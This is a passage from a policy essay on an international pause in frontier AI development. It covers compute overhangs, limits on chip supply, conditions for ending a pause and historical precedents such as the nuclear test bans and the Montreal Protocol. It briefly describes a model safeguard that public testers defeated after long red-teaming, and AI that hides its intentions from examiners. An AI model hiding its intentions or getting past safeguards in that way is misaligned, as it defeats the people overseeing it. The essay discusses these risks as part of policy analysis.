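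The threat is weaker still against a secret project, because its older or smuggled chips would have no such switch. Disabling the cheating country's declared data centres would punish that country without stopping the project. The other country could impose sanctions, restart its own development or attack the site, as MIRI's draft would allow. To attack, it would need to know where the site is, and an attack between nuclear powers could start a war far more destructive than the loss of some data centres.

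## What builds up during a pause, and how it ends

A pause on building stronger AI wouldn't by itself stop the factories that make AI chips. When the pause ended, developers could have far more compute than when it began, and they might use it to make years of progress in weeks. People usually call this stored-up computing power a compute overhang. Opponents of a pause often raise this risk, and some people who want a slowdown worry about it too.

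### How large the overhang could be

Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months, so a five-year halt would allow ten doublings and leave developers with about 1,000 times as much compute. Extra chips bring diminishing returns. If research output grows with the square root of compute, as Gan also assumes, research capacity would be about 32 times as large. In this model, going from AI that can do a software engineer's work to AI that outperforms the best experts takes 18 months at full speed. After the halt, it would take about one month.

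Compute may not keep growing that fast. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that OpenAI's compute stock has been growing about 2.2-fold a year, a rate that would increase it roughly 50-fold over five years. Research capacity would then be about seven times as large, and the 18-month stretch would take about four months. Epoch AI expects even this growth to slow, because each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to the time between starting a project and using it.

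A pause could also reduce the demand for chips. Toby Ord thinks a long moratorium would discourage speculative investment, and several opponents of a pause expect it to crash the AI market. A crashed industry wouldn't buy 1,000 times as many chips, so those opponents can't easily object to the overhang as well. But there would still be demand for chips if customers could keep using existing models, so some overhang seems likely unless governments prevent it.

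### What a sudden jump would do

Extra compute can make the end of a pause safer if developers don't use it to speed up. In Gan's model, a lab that waits a year can then develop its AI at the old pace with one eighth of its compute instead of half, and use the difference for safety research. The estimate that a one-year pause would cut the risk from 75% to 40% assumes the lab keeps to the old pace. If it still put half of its compute into capability research, it would finish in about 11 months instead of 18 and have less time to learn from each new model.

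The model probably understates the danger of a jump, because its step hazard doesn't depend on how fast AI advances. Speed would matter a great deal to a government that needs a month to notice a problem and agree on a response.

Tom Davidson made the most detailed version of the objection in July 2026, in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*. He compares Plan A to a city that stops a fire at its gates and then studies it from huge structures of dry wood. Under the plan, the world's compute grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. Most of this growth comes before the five-year halt, during which the plan's figures imply only a 3- to 30-fold increase. The AI Futures Project estimates that every tenfold increase in compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. At that rate, an explosion that would have taken a year before this growth would take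 two weeks if the deal collapsed in 2033, and less than a day if it collapsed in 2040.

With Gan's square root instead, the 2040 explosion would take nearly four days. The difference hardly matters to a government that has to detect the explosion, decide what to do and act.

Davidson adds that many more projects could start an intelligence explosion by then. Ord likewise worries that a moratorium could leave many developers just below the limit, ready to race when it lifts. The overhang also makes the agreement less stable, because it gives countries less time to respond to a breakout. A government that thinks a rival could build superintelligence within a week will be tempted to build it first.

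How much the overhang matters depends on how dangerous AI would have been without the deal. Davidson points out that if an ordinary intelligence explosion would kill everyone with 99% probability, making it 100 times as fast can't add much risk. But if the risk was only 10%, because a shortage of compute would have prevented an explosion, then building the missing compute could create the disaster the deal was supposed to prevent. The overhang is therefore a stronger objection for people who are moderately worried about AI than for MIRI.

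### Limiting the chips as well

The obvious remedy is to limit the supply of chips as well as their use. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button" with controls at chip factories and on chip distribution, and a ceiling on training. In his interview with Wiblin, Ord says he would, if necessary, extend controls to the handful of companies that make the essential chipmaking equipment.

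Plan A acknowledges the overhang but would still have the chips built. One reason is the worry that algorithms will leak to secret projects. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by a co-author of the plan, gives another. Extra compute lets developers accept a "safety tax" by using a safer method that needs more chips to get the same result. For example, they could keep a model reasoning in text people can read, even if it would reason more efficiently in a form nobody can read.

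If the deal collapsed, the two countries would destroy the data centres built under it. Davidson has doubts about this threat, partly because the countries would also have to destroy the chip factories and the robots that could rebuild them, which by then would make up most of the physical economy. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote Plan A, accepts that the plan depends on this threat. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* reports his view that building the data centres is wise only if secret projects are a serious concern and both verification and mutual destruction are reliable.

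Davidson leans towards reversing Plan A, so that governments stop adding chips and let AI improve slowly through software. He admits that software is harder to keep from secret projects and that the resulting systems may be harder to understand. But governments could allow more chips later if this approach turned out badly, whereas a government that had built too many chips would have to persuade people to destroy something enormously valuable. That is a good reason to start with fewer chips while nobody knows whether the agreement will last.

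Governments could also lift the limit gradually. If they doubled the permitted size of a training run every six months after a five-year halt, the largest runs would grow at the same rate as before the halt, but five years behind. The extra chips would let more developers train at each new limit, but not above it. Gradual lifting deals with the overhang only if the agreement is still in force.

### Better algorithms under a fixed limit

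While chips accumulate during a pause, researchers would also keep finding ways to get more from the same amount of compute, so a fixed compute limit would allow more capable models over time. At the threefold yearly improvement that Scher and colleagues report, a training run within their limit of 10²⁴ FLOP could match DeepSeek-V3 after one year. After five years, a run at the limit could match one that would have needed 243 times as much compute at the start of the pause.

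In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (Barnett, 2023), Matthew Barnett estimated that 10²⁴ FLOP should eventually be enough to train human-level AI. This figure is even more worrying because it is also the most MIRI's draft would allow. Intelligence can run on 12 watts, as it does in the human brain, and Barnett based his figure on an estimate of how much computation the brain does. A run of that size cost only about $1 million in 2023, and the price of computation has halved every two to three years since 1945. Barnett wrote that even if an international ban raised the cost of hardware by 1,000%, about a decade of further progress could cancel the increase.

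These projections assume that research continues at its usual speed, but a limit on compute would probably slow it. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models investment in compute as also producing better algorithms, so slower growth in compute slows algorithmic progress too. But the model excludes AI that improves its own software without more compute, which is the kind of progress people now fear most. A sudden discovery could also break the trend. In the discussion of *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, a commenter asked about a secret project that worked out a brainlike design. The reply was that sudden leaps to designs that need far less compute than frontier systems have been rare.

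Governments that want to hold AI at its present level would have to tighten the limit every year or restrict research, as MIRI's draft does. If they left the limit alone, AI would keep advancing, which is closer to pacing than to a pause. Some people might prefer that, but nobody would have chosen the speed. Ordinary computers would also be a growing problem. According to Astral Codex Ten, Plan A says governments might have to redesign consumer chips so that nobody could train AI on them, or cap production and let manufacturers trade permits, if production of consumer hardware looked likely to reach about twice its current level.

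### Who decides, and on what evidence

Most proposals for an agreement cover the restrictions in more detail than how to lift them. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examines eight earlier agreements, including treaties on nuclear weapons, biological weapons and the ozone layer. None of them defines a goal that would end the agreement once it was met. They mostly specify how long the agreement lasts and how an unhappy member can leave.

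Finke assumes that China and the members of NATO have agreed to a limit on training compute, and that none of them can switch off another's chips. He separates conditions for raising the limit from conditions for ending the agreement altogether, and expects a series of gradual increases. He then grades the possible conditions by how well they track the real danger, how easily countries could check them, and how much freedom they leave each country:

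| What would loosen or end the limit | Tracks the danger | Easy to check | National freedom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing specified | Medium | High | Low |
| A fixed date | Low | High | Medium |
| A member withdraws over extraordinary events | Low | Low | High |
| No serious AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium |
| A single global AI project exists | Medium | High | Low |
| Enough progress on safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium |
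| Members agree on the conditions later | Not graded | Not graded | High |

A fixed end date is the easiest condition to check, but developers who expect the pause to lapse can spend the time preparing to race. A lack of incidents is weak evidence that resuming is safe, because the models people use during a pause may be much safer than the ones developers would build afterwards. Someone who wanted to prolong the pause could also cause an incident on purpose.

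Progress on safety comes closest to what people care about, but they would need a way to recognise it. The countries could appoint a council of experts and ask it whether lifting the limit would noticeably raise the chance of human extinction over, say, the next 25 years. Governments might not accept the answer if they weigh the dangers differently or are more cautious than the experts. Finke suggests the council could instead judge solutions to a list of agreed problems, like the prize problems in mathematics. A solution might be a proof that an AI system can't produce certain harmful outputs, or a full account of the concepts a model uses to reach its answers.

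Tests might be more practical, but they can be misleading. Finke describes a safeguard that testers attacked for a total of 3,000 hours. No tester got harmful output in all ten test cases, although they often succeeded in some. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded in all ten within five days. A council that had relied on the first test would have lifted the limit too early. The "medium" grade for how easily countries could check progress on safety therefore seems too high.

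His own recommendation postpones the hardest part, which is setting the conditions for raising the limit. The agreement would last five years, and during that time a new organisation would propose conditions covering AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society. If the members couldn't agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. A member could leave earlier, with four months' notice, if something extraordinary happened, such as a country outside the agreement suddenly acquiring enough chips to compete. He chose four months because that is the fastest anyone has built a frontier data centre so far. MIRI's draft requires twelve months' notice.

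What happens if governments can't agree matters a great deal. Under Finke's plan, a government that wants to resume development can reject every proposed condition and wait for the five years to run out. If lifting a moratorium requires everyone's consent, a government that wants to keep it can reject every safety case, perhaps because it is behind and would lose the race that followed. In both cases, the experts might do their work perfectly without affecting the result.

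Plan A has no fixed procedure for such disputes. One critic thought this gap would stop governments from signing, since any procedure that suited the United States would tend not to suit China. The AI Futures Project replied that it had debated how much structure to impose and would welcome a better design. It thought that open research and the threat to destroy data centres would improve on the present situation even if countries had to settle each dispute as it arose.

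### Whether a temporary pause could become permanent

Barnett put the chance of an indefinite pause at between 10% and 50%. He meant legal restrictions that delay advanced AI by more than ten years and have no predictable end, though they needn't last forever. He saw three ways it could happen:

1. Governments could ban advanced AI openly, as many have banned human cloning.
2. They could keep extending a pause that was supposed to be short. Germany's three-month nuclear moratorium of 2011 became part of a complete phase-out.
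3. They could allow AI in principle but regulate it so strictly that nobody could build it, which he compares to nuclear power in the United States.

He considered the second route the natural result of a temporary pause. If developers have to prove that a new system is safe, they may fail for decades, because the main fear is of AI that hides its intentions even from people who examine it closely. People who want to protect their jobs, or who simply dislike change, could join the campaign to keep the ban. Because of the overhang, a longer pause would also mean a bigger jump when it ends, so each year governments would have a better reason to extend it again.

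Barnett thought an indefinite pause would probably do more harm than good. It would delay cures and prosperity, while the benefits of extra research time would shrink. He also doubted that governments could sustain one for more than a few decades without a global police state. A country that broke the ban might become richer than the rest of the world combined, and governments can't even stop one another from becoming tax havens. He was much less sure about a brief pause and was open to compulsory liability insurance and licences for powerful AI.

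One commenter replied that states would almost certainly give up the pause before they accepted totalitarian rule, so campaigning for a pause adds little to that danger. Another objected that a pause could let safe kinds of AI through as researchers learned to recognise them. Barnett also argued in 2023 that little evidence from real systems supported the case for catastrophe. The incidents of 2026 provide some, but they don't show how long a pause should last.

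His argument about extensions still seems right for a moratorium like Ord's, although Ord would say this is the purpose. Someone who expects AI to cure their disease could reasonably ask what evidence would ever be enough to end it.

### Whether an agreement would last long enough

Many supporters of a slowdown worry about the opposite, that the agreement will collapse before researchers have finished. According to Friedman, Plan A gives the agreement about a 48% chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years. If the risk were the same every year, it would be a little over 6% a year, and an agreement would have a 72% chance of lasting five years but only a 14% chance of lasting the thirty years that MIRI's halt could need.

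A complete halt would probably do no better, according to a passage quoted in *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, which says that even a well-run one "would plausibly collapse within a decade or so" into another race. New START, the last of the nuclear treaties that *Introducing Plan A* cites as a warning, expired in 2026. It had a ten-year term and one possible five-year extension, and the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* notes that no long-term arrangement was ready to replace it.

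Collapse seems more likely than an endless pause if the pause depends on a treaty between rivals. Barnett's German and American examples are national policies, which a single government can keep for as long as its voters accept them, whereas a treaty between the United States and China would end as soon as either withdrew. He thinks the prospect of great wealth would tempt countries to break a ban, which is also a reason to expect an early end. He mentions the 1963 ban on most nuclear tests, which lasted, but it left countries free to test underground. Both failures could happen together if the treaty collapsed while one country's domestic ban stayed in force.

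If a pause collapses early, researchers would still keep what they had learned, so the pause wouldn't necessarily have been a mistake. But *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* warns that a badly run pause could leave the world worse off, with more chips, less political support for another attempt, and no lead left over rivals. Its author still puts the chance of a great future at 50% with a crude ten-year limit on compute, compared with 20% with no slowdown and 95% if people carry out Plan A well for ten years. These are one person's guesses, and Plan A's authors forecast about a 50% chance that it would be carried out that well.

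Their forecast also strengthens Davidson's case for limiting the supply of chips from the start. Nearly every other safeguard at the end of a pause depends on governments still cooperating. If cooperation broke down, limits on chip production would still have left fewer chips to speed up a race, at least until the factories restarted.

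## Whether societies have held back valuable technologies before

A pause would require governments and companies to leave something valuable unbuilt. Grace disputes the common view that such restraint never lasts long because somebody will always build a technology that offers enough money or power. She lists technologies that people have developed far more slowly than they could have because of worries about safety or ethics, including nuclear energy, genetically modified food, human cloning and a vaccine against strep A, a bacterium that kills about 500,000 people a year. American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s.

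Grace also thinks economic pressure is weaker than people assume. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould affected bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, even though bacterial illnesses were killing about 300,000 Americans a year. Penicillin shows how slowly a technology can advance when few people work on it, but many people are working on AI. Cases in which people deliberately stopped a technology are therefore better evidence about a pause.

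### Scientists who stopped their own experiments

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different species and copy it inside bacteria. They mostly used *E. coli*, which also lives in the human gut, so some feared that an altered strain could escape and spread cancer genes or antibiotic resistance. In July 1974, eleven leading researchers published a letter in *Science* asking scientists everywhere to join them in putting off two types of experiment (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, 1974). One would give bacteria new toxins or new antibiotic resistance, and the other would link DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself in bacteria.

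The pause would last until researchers had assessed the hazards better or found ways to stop the molecules from spreading. The signatories admitted that they had little data and that it would delay or perhaps prevent some worthwhile experiments.

Many scientists protested the halt in recombinant DNA work, but everyone complied, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. In February 1975, about 150 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California, along with lawyers and 16 journalists. The scientists agreed, though not unanimously, to resume the work under strict rules, ending the complete halt after about seven months. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most American medical research, issued detailed rules in July 1976. Riskier experiments required precautions such as airlocks,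 or bacteria weakened so that only about one in 100 million should survive outside the laboratory.

The feared disasters never happened. Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and recombinant DNA*, wrote that scientists had since done hundreds of millions of recombinant DNA experiments without any documented harm to public health. The halt therefore did little harm, but it may not have prevented any disasters. In a 1977 interview quoted in the history magazine Distillations, Berg said that the halt had been right at the time but that he didn't know what he would say if he had to decide again.

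The halt to some recombinant DNA experiments held partly because the scientists who called for it were giving up their own work. Few of those who signed the 2023 letter on AI ran the laboratories they wanted to stop, which may help explain why the letter failed. The NIH also paid for most of the DNA research and could withhold money from anyone who broke its rules, whereas no public agency has that power over OpenAI or Anthropic. Paul Berg, who led the call for the halt, doubted that the method would work again where people had strong economic interests or deep moral disagreements.

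In 2014, the US government again used its funding to restrain gain-of-function research, which gives viruses new abilities. Scientists had made bird flu spread through the air between ferrets, and federal laboratories had recently had several accidents with dangerous germs. In October, the White House stopped new funding for experiments that could be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more contagious in mammals. It asked scientists with other sources of money to stop voluntarily. The pause also covered some research that could help against outbreaks, and the government later exempted several projects.

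Officials lifted the pause in December 2017, after just over three years, once they had a procedure for reviewing such experiments. Nobody had shown by then that the research was safe, and the argument continued until President Trump ordered a new halt to funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in May 2025. An AI pause could end the same way if governments required only a review procedure to lift it, without specifying what a developer had to prove.

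### Limits that nuclear rivals could accept

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain exploded 231 nuclear weapons in the atmosphere between 1953 and 1958 (Burr and Montford, *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, 2003). Radioactive fallout from the tests frightened people around the world. In March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing, and in August President Eisenhower offered to stop for a year while the three countries negotiated a permanent ban. All three hurried through some last tests in September and October. Developers who expected a limit on AI training might likewise hurry through training runs before it took effect.

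The moratorium then held for almost three years without inspections. The negotiators spent most of that time arguing about how to verify a treaty. Scientists from both sides had concluded that 170 monitoring posts could detect explosions in the atmosphere as small as one kiloton, and 90% of underground explosions down to five kilotons. But an underground test could look like an earthquake, so the Americans wanted to visit suspicious sites. They asked for 20 inspections a year and eventually considered accepting five or six, while the Soviets never agreed to more than three. Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, later wrote that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". New American data worsened the dispute by wrongly suggesting that underground tests were much harder to identify than the scientists had thought.

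On 1 September 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, the Soviet Union started testing again. It held 31 tests in three months, including the largest nuclear explosion in history, according to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. The United States resumed underground tests that September and atmospheric tests the following April. *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50* (Kimball and Boese, 2003) reports that the nuclear powers carried out a record 178 tests in 1962. The moratorium's collapse led to a burst of testing, and Davidson fears a similar burst of AI development if an AI agreement fails.

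In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to ban nuclear tests in the atmosphere, underwater and in space. The Partial Test Ban Treaty, also called the Limited Test Ban Treaty, still allowed underground tests because the governments couldn't verify a ban on them. Leaving them out removed the need for inspections, and the final negotiations took less than two weeks. The three original members have kept the ban for more than 60 years. France and China did not sign, and they continued testing above ground, France until 1974 and China until 1980.

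The treaty greatly reduced fallout but did little to reduce the two superpowers' military strength. To win over his generals, President Kennedy promised them a vigorous programme of underground tests and more money for the weapons laboratories. He also told the Senate, in a message reproduced by the American Presidency Project, that the tests since 1959 had not substantially changed the strategic balance. Kimball and Boese add that the treaty weakened public pressure for a complete ban by removing the most visible part of the arms race. Governments did not finish a comprehensive treaty until 1996, and it has never come into force.

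An AI treaty could repeat this result. Large training runs resemble atmospheric tests because they are fairly easy to notice from outside, while research on small clusters resembles underground tests. Governments might agree to limit large runs and leave small-cluster research alone. Because training needs so much compute, that would slow AI development more than the 1963 treaty slowed weapons development, but it could also persuade the public that politicians had solved the problem.

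New START limited the United States and Russia, the two largest nuclear powers, to deploying up to 1,550 warheads each on 700 long-range missiles and bombers (NTD, *US–Russia New START Treaty Expires, Ending Binding Limits on Strategic Nuclear Arms*, 2026). The treaty lasted 15 years, until 5 February 2026. Russia had offered to keep to the limits informally for another year, but Liang (2026) reports in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* that the United States never formally replied. American officials objected that the treaty ignored Russia's shorter-range weapons and China's growing arsenal. China refused to negotiate until the other two had made cuts. According to the Federation of American Scientists, this is the first time since 1972 that no treaty has limited strategic nuclear weapons.

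The expiry didn't immediately end all restraint on either side. Russia's foreign minister said in February that his country would keep to the old limits as long as the United States did. On 19 November, the American, Russian and Chinese presidents met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that their statement contained no steps towards limits. In December, the association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) said that no negotiations were under way.

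New START became harder to renew partly because a third country was catching up. An AI treaty between the United States and China would face the same problem if, say, a Gulf state or a European company approached the frontier. To prevent this, MIRI's draft agreement would deny chips to countries that don't join.

### Products with a replacement

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were cheap, useful gases in refrigerators and spray cans. In 1974 two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light. British scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica in 1985. Two years later, governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which at first required rich countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. They soon tightened the requirement to a nearly complete phase-out, by 1996 in rich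 countries and 2010 in poorer ones. Every member of the United Nations has joined.

To phase out CFCs, industry had to redesign equipment and find other chemicals, but people could still have refrigerators. A few large companies made most of the CFCs, and they could sell the replacements. Rich countries helped poorer ones pay for the change, and countries in the treaty restricted trade in CFCs with those outside it.

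Scientists could also check compliance by sampling the air. In 2018 they reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned gas, had been rising for about five years, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell again after the Chinese authorities acted. The violation did limited damage because the ozone layer responds slowly. A secret AI project wouldn't leave a trace in the air, and it might do much more harm in five years.

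Nuclear power shows that countries can also restrain a large industry even when they give up a lot by doing so. In 1973 the US Atomic Energy Commission predicted that nuclear power would provide more than half of America's electricity by 2000. It has provided about 20% since the late 1980s. No American reactor whose construction began after 1978 produced power until 2023.

The United States never banned nuclear power, but AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* estimates that safety oversight made plants about ten times as expensive to build. Companies then built fewer plants, so they had fewer chances to learn to build them cheaply. Regulators had little reason to relax the rules, because the public would blame them for an accident but give them little credit for a plant that ran safely. Slower growth in demand for electricity and competition from fossil fuels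 also discouraged construction.

Germany's parliament passed a law in 2002 to phase out nuclear power, extended the reactors' lives in 2010, and reversed itself again after the Fukushima disaster in 2011. The last three reactors closed in April 2023, even though Russia's invasion of Ukraine had caused an energy crisis. AI Impacts estimates that restrictions on nuclear power have sometimes caused countries tens of billions of dollars in losses and thousands of deaths a year.

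Both countries are good evidence for Barnett's worry that an AI pause could outlast its purpose. They also show that voters will accept a large cost if it is spread across many people and they have another way to get what they need. But their decisions didn't stop other countries from using nuclear power. France still gets most of its electricity from it, and China is building more reactors than any other country.

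### Norms without inspectors

After Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly the cloned sheep in 1997, many countries banned cloning human beings. In 2005 the UN General Assembly called for a worldwide ban in a nonbinding declaration. The United States still has no federal law against cloning a person, but nobody is known to have done it there or anywhere else.

Scientists have been nearly as reluctant to edit the genes of embryos and create babies who could pass the changes on to their own children. The known exception is the Chinese scientist He Jiankui, who announced in November 2018 the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited to make them resistant to HIV. A third edited baby was born in 2019. Scientists in China and abroad condemned the experiment, a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison, and China later made implanting edited embryos a crime. Grace finds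 this restraint striking because countries seem to exercise it without any explicit agreement, even though genetic changes might make their people more competitive.

Forgoing embryo editing might mean losing a future way to prevent some inherited diseases, although most couples at risk can already screen their embryos and choose a healthy one. The norm against editing didn't stop He Jiankui, but it ended his project and probably discouraged imitators. The norm had these effects because he announced what he had done, and a government with a secret AI project would have strong reasons not to announce it.

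Toby Ord puts more weight on norms than most people in the AI debate. In his interview with Wiblin, he recalls that between about 1880 and 1920, intellectuals of all kinds discussed eugenics, the attempt to improve the human population by controlling who has children. They expected everyone to use genetic technology for this once it existed. Ord imagines they would be surprised that people now have the technology and don't use it that way. He says this is because "we stopped wanting to do it", not because inspectors are watching every laboratory, as he thinks those intellectuals would assume.

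Ord's other example is women gaining the vote in England. An economist who expected people to follow their own interests would have predicted that men would keep their power. Ord thinks men shared it largely because they came to believe it was right. He would like people to form a similar moral conviction against the most reckless AI research, such as work that makes models more capable by making their reasoning impossible for people to read. Researchers might refuse to do such work, however much they were paid, if they thought it would make them among the worst people who ever lived.

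These norms took a long time to develop. Eugenics became disreputable after governments had forcibly sterilised hundreds of thousands of people and Nazi Germany had murdered disabled people in its name. British women had to campaign hard for the vote, and won it on the same terms as men in 1928, 62 years after Parliament received their first mass petition. Ord's median date for an AI that could take over the world is only twelve years away. The norm against cloning people formed much faster, but hardly anyone's career or fortune depended on cloning people.

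Norms have also failed where a government saw military value in breaking them. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 convention against biological weapons, which had no inspections, and secretly ran an enormous weapons programme. AI Impacts cites this programme as its best example of a government secretly doing what most people consider unethical. A norm would therefore probably restrain AI researchers and companies better than it would restrain a military that felt threatened.

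### How AI compares

The table compares the cases with frontier AI on five features that seem to have mattered. The entries are rough judgements:

| What people restrained | Money at stake | Military value | Visible from outside | Who had to hold back | Substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA experiments | Little at the time | Possible | Hardly | A small research field | Safer experiments |
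| Atmospheric nuclear tests | Little | High | Very | Three governments | Underground tests |
| Cloned or gene-edited babies | Some | Low | Hardly | Laboratories and clinics everywhere | Embryo screening, in most cases |
| Gain-of-function research | Little | Some | Hardly | Mostly US-funded laboratories | Other experiments, in part |
| CFCs | Billions of dollars | Low | Yes, in air samples | A few large producers, then every country | Other chemicals |
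| Nuclear power plants | Tens of billions of dollars a year | Low | Very | One country at a time | Other sources of electricity |
| Deployed nuclear warheads | Little | Very high | Partly | Two governments | Weapons the treaty left out |
| Frontier AI | Possibly trillions of dollars | High | Data centres yes, research hardly | A few companies, mostly in two countries | Existing models and specialised AI, in part |

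Sceptics reply to Grace that most of these technologies offered far less profit or power than AI does, and the table largely supports them. None of the cases combines profit and power on the scale people expect from AI. Nuclear power, for example, was worth a lot of money but gave no country a decisive military advantage, and atmospheric nuclear tests had military value but little commercial value.

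AI companies can also collect the profits more easily, by selling subscriptions. AI Impacts considers this the biggest reason to doubt its own examples. Reflecting some sunlight back into space, a form of geoengineering, could prevent $1 trillion to $10 trillion of damage from global warming each year and might cost only a thousandth as much, but no company could charge the whole world for cooler weather. Deliberately infecting volunteers might have brought covid vaccines to the public more than a month earlier and saved thousands of lives, without earning the manufacturers much more. A commenter on *muddling along is more likely than dystopia* adds that a developer can train and release a model within a year and probably recover the money within a few more. Nuclear plants take much longer to pay off, so politicians gave up less by regulating them strictly.

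AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* collects cases in which someone had a strong reason to pursue a technology and didn't. Lists like this can show that restraint is possible, but they leave out failed attempts, so we can't use them to estimate how often restraint succeeds.

Grace points out that nobody gains from a superintelligence they can't control. That answers part of the argument about profit, but only for builders who believe they would lose control. The July incident at OpenAI may have changed some minds, much as Fukushima did in Germany. AI Impacts finds that people keep citing such accidents for decades, but it can't tell how much the accidents contributed to the restraint.

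Frontier AI would be easier to limit than many of the earlier technologies in two ways. Only a few companies can build frontier models, in data centres too large to hide easily, and most proposals would let customers keep using today's models as a partial substitute. A limit on the largest training runs would therefore be more like the 1963 treaty or the Montreal Protocol than like a ban on all AI research, since such research is hard for inspectors to detect and has no obvious substitute.

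The earlier restraints succeeded without perfect compliance. France and China kept testing nuclear weapons, three edited babies were born from He Jiankui's experiment, and factories in China released CFC-11 for years, yet each restraint still mostly achieved its aim. AI Impacts points out that earlier risks mostly grew with the amount of technology people used, so two nuclear plants were about twice as dangerous as one, whereas a single powerful AI system might endanger everyone. If so, a treaty as successful as the Montreal Protocol could still fail, though a small secret project would probably need years to catch up.

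The historical record is enough to reject the claim that nobody can stop a valuable technology. It gives reasonable support to a limited agreement between rivals on something both can observe, especially if they have a substitute, but much less to a worldwide halt lasting decades. Even after Hiroshima, the countries with nuclear weapons agreed to limit their tests and the size of their arsenals but never to give up the weapons.

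A ban on superintelligence has one advantage over a ban on nuclear weapons: nobody has built superintelligence yet, so no army depends on it and no customer would have to give it up. The same was true of human cloning in 1997, but cloning had not attracted the hundreds of billions of dollars that investors are now spending to build superintelligence.

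## Two meanings of optimism

The historical record suggests that people could limit frontier AI, but it doesn't show whether they will. Almost everyone in this debate claims to be an optimist, but some are making a forecast about AI and others a claim about what people can do. Someone can believe one without the other. For example, a person who thinks the odds are poor may also think that people could do a lot to improve them.

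### Presents and treehouses

In *Conditional Optimism*, the economist Paul Romer distinguishes two kinds of optimist. A complacent optimist is like a child who expects presents. A conditional optimist is like a child planning a treehouse, who thinks it will be great if she can find wood and nails and talk her friends into helping.

Romer came up with the comparison in 2016, while discussing a paper about natural resources. Over two centuries, annual extraction had grown by a factor of 100 to 1,000, yet prices showed no long-run tendency to rise, because inventors kept finding better ways to extract resources. Someone asked how this optimistic result fitted with the danger of climate change. Romer, who later won a Nobel prize for his work on where new technology comes from, answered that progress only looks free. It costs little compared with what it brings, but it comes from what people do,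 and with bad incentives they will do harmful things. For example, if nobody pays for the damage from burning coal, a cheaper way to mine it makes the world worse off.

He therefore wanted governments to put a small tax on greenhouse gases and commit to raising it steadily, so that inventors would look for ways to avoid paying it. His optimism is conditional. If governments create incentives like these, living standards can keep rising while the damage shrinks.

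Both sides of the AI debate could cite Romer. Supporters of a pause can compare an international agreement to the treehouse, since both take resources and willing partners. Opponents can say that Romer wanted to redirect inventors and never proposed to stop them. The AI proposal closest to Romer's view is probably Amodei's fifth principle, which would let companies pass a capability threshold only if they had made matching gains in safety.

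The writer Jason Crawford made a similar distinction in 2020. Descriptive optimism is the expectation that things will go well, and it depends on the facts. In this sense, Crawford was mildly optimistic about the fight against the coronavirus and fairly pessimistic about American politics. Prescriptive optimism is a decision to work for a good outcome, which he thinks a person can make however bad the facts are. He likes the motto "pessimism of the intellect, optimism of the will", which goes back to the French writer Romain Rolland and the Italian Marxist Antonio Gramsci.

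Romer's conditional optimism is a claim that a certain plan would work, and he could be wrong. Crawford's prescriptive optimism is a commitment, which can be brave or foolish but can't be false. For example, a person can resolve to save a burning house without claiming that it can still be saved.

One of Crawford's readers noticed another problem. The reader expected things to work out as long as other people did what was needed, and called this conditional optimism too, but asked whether someone with this view is also optimistic that those people will do it.

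### Separating the forecast from the difference people can make

Three numbers are enough to answer that reader. Let *a* be the chance that "we" act, where acting means something specific, such as the United States and China agreeing to limit AI development and keeping the agreement. Then

P(good) = *a* × P(good if we act) + (1 − *a*) × P(good if we do not)

The left side is the forecast. What acting adds is the difference between the two probabilities on the right. Here are four people with different beliefs:

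| | Chance that we act | Good if we act | Good if we do not | Forecast | Acting adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gloomy, but believes in action | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.23 | 0.30 |
| Gloomy and fatalistic | 0.1 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0 |
| Cheerful and complacent | 0.1 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.02 |
| Cheerful because people will act | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.2 | 0.88 | 0.75 |

The first two people would give the same answer if a survey asked how likely AI is to turn out well. But the first is pessimistic mostly about what people will do. If she came to think the chance of action was 50%, her forecast would rise from 0.23 to 0.35. Nothing anyone did would change the second person's forecast.

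The third person sounds much more optimistic than the first but sees almost nothing to gain from acting. Yet if the bad outcome is human extinction, then by Toby Ord's arithmetic, reducing the risk by even two percentage points is worth 160 million lives on average. To justify doing nothing, the third person also has to think that acting would be very expensive or do harm in some other way.

The fourth person is cheerful without being complacent, but her forecast holds only if people act. If it persuaded everyone else to relax, nobody would act, and the chance of a good outcome would fall to 0.2.

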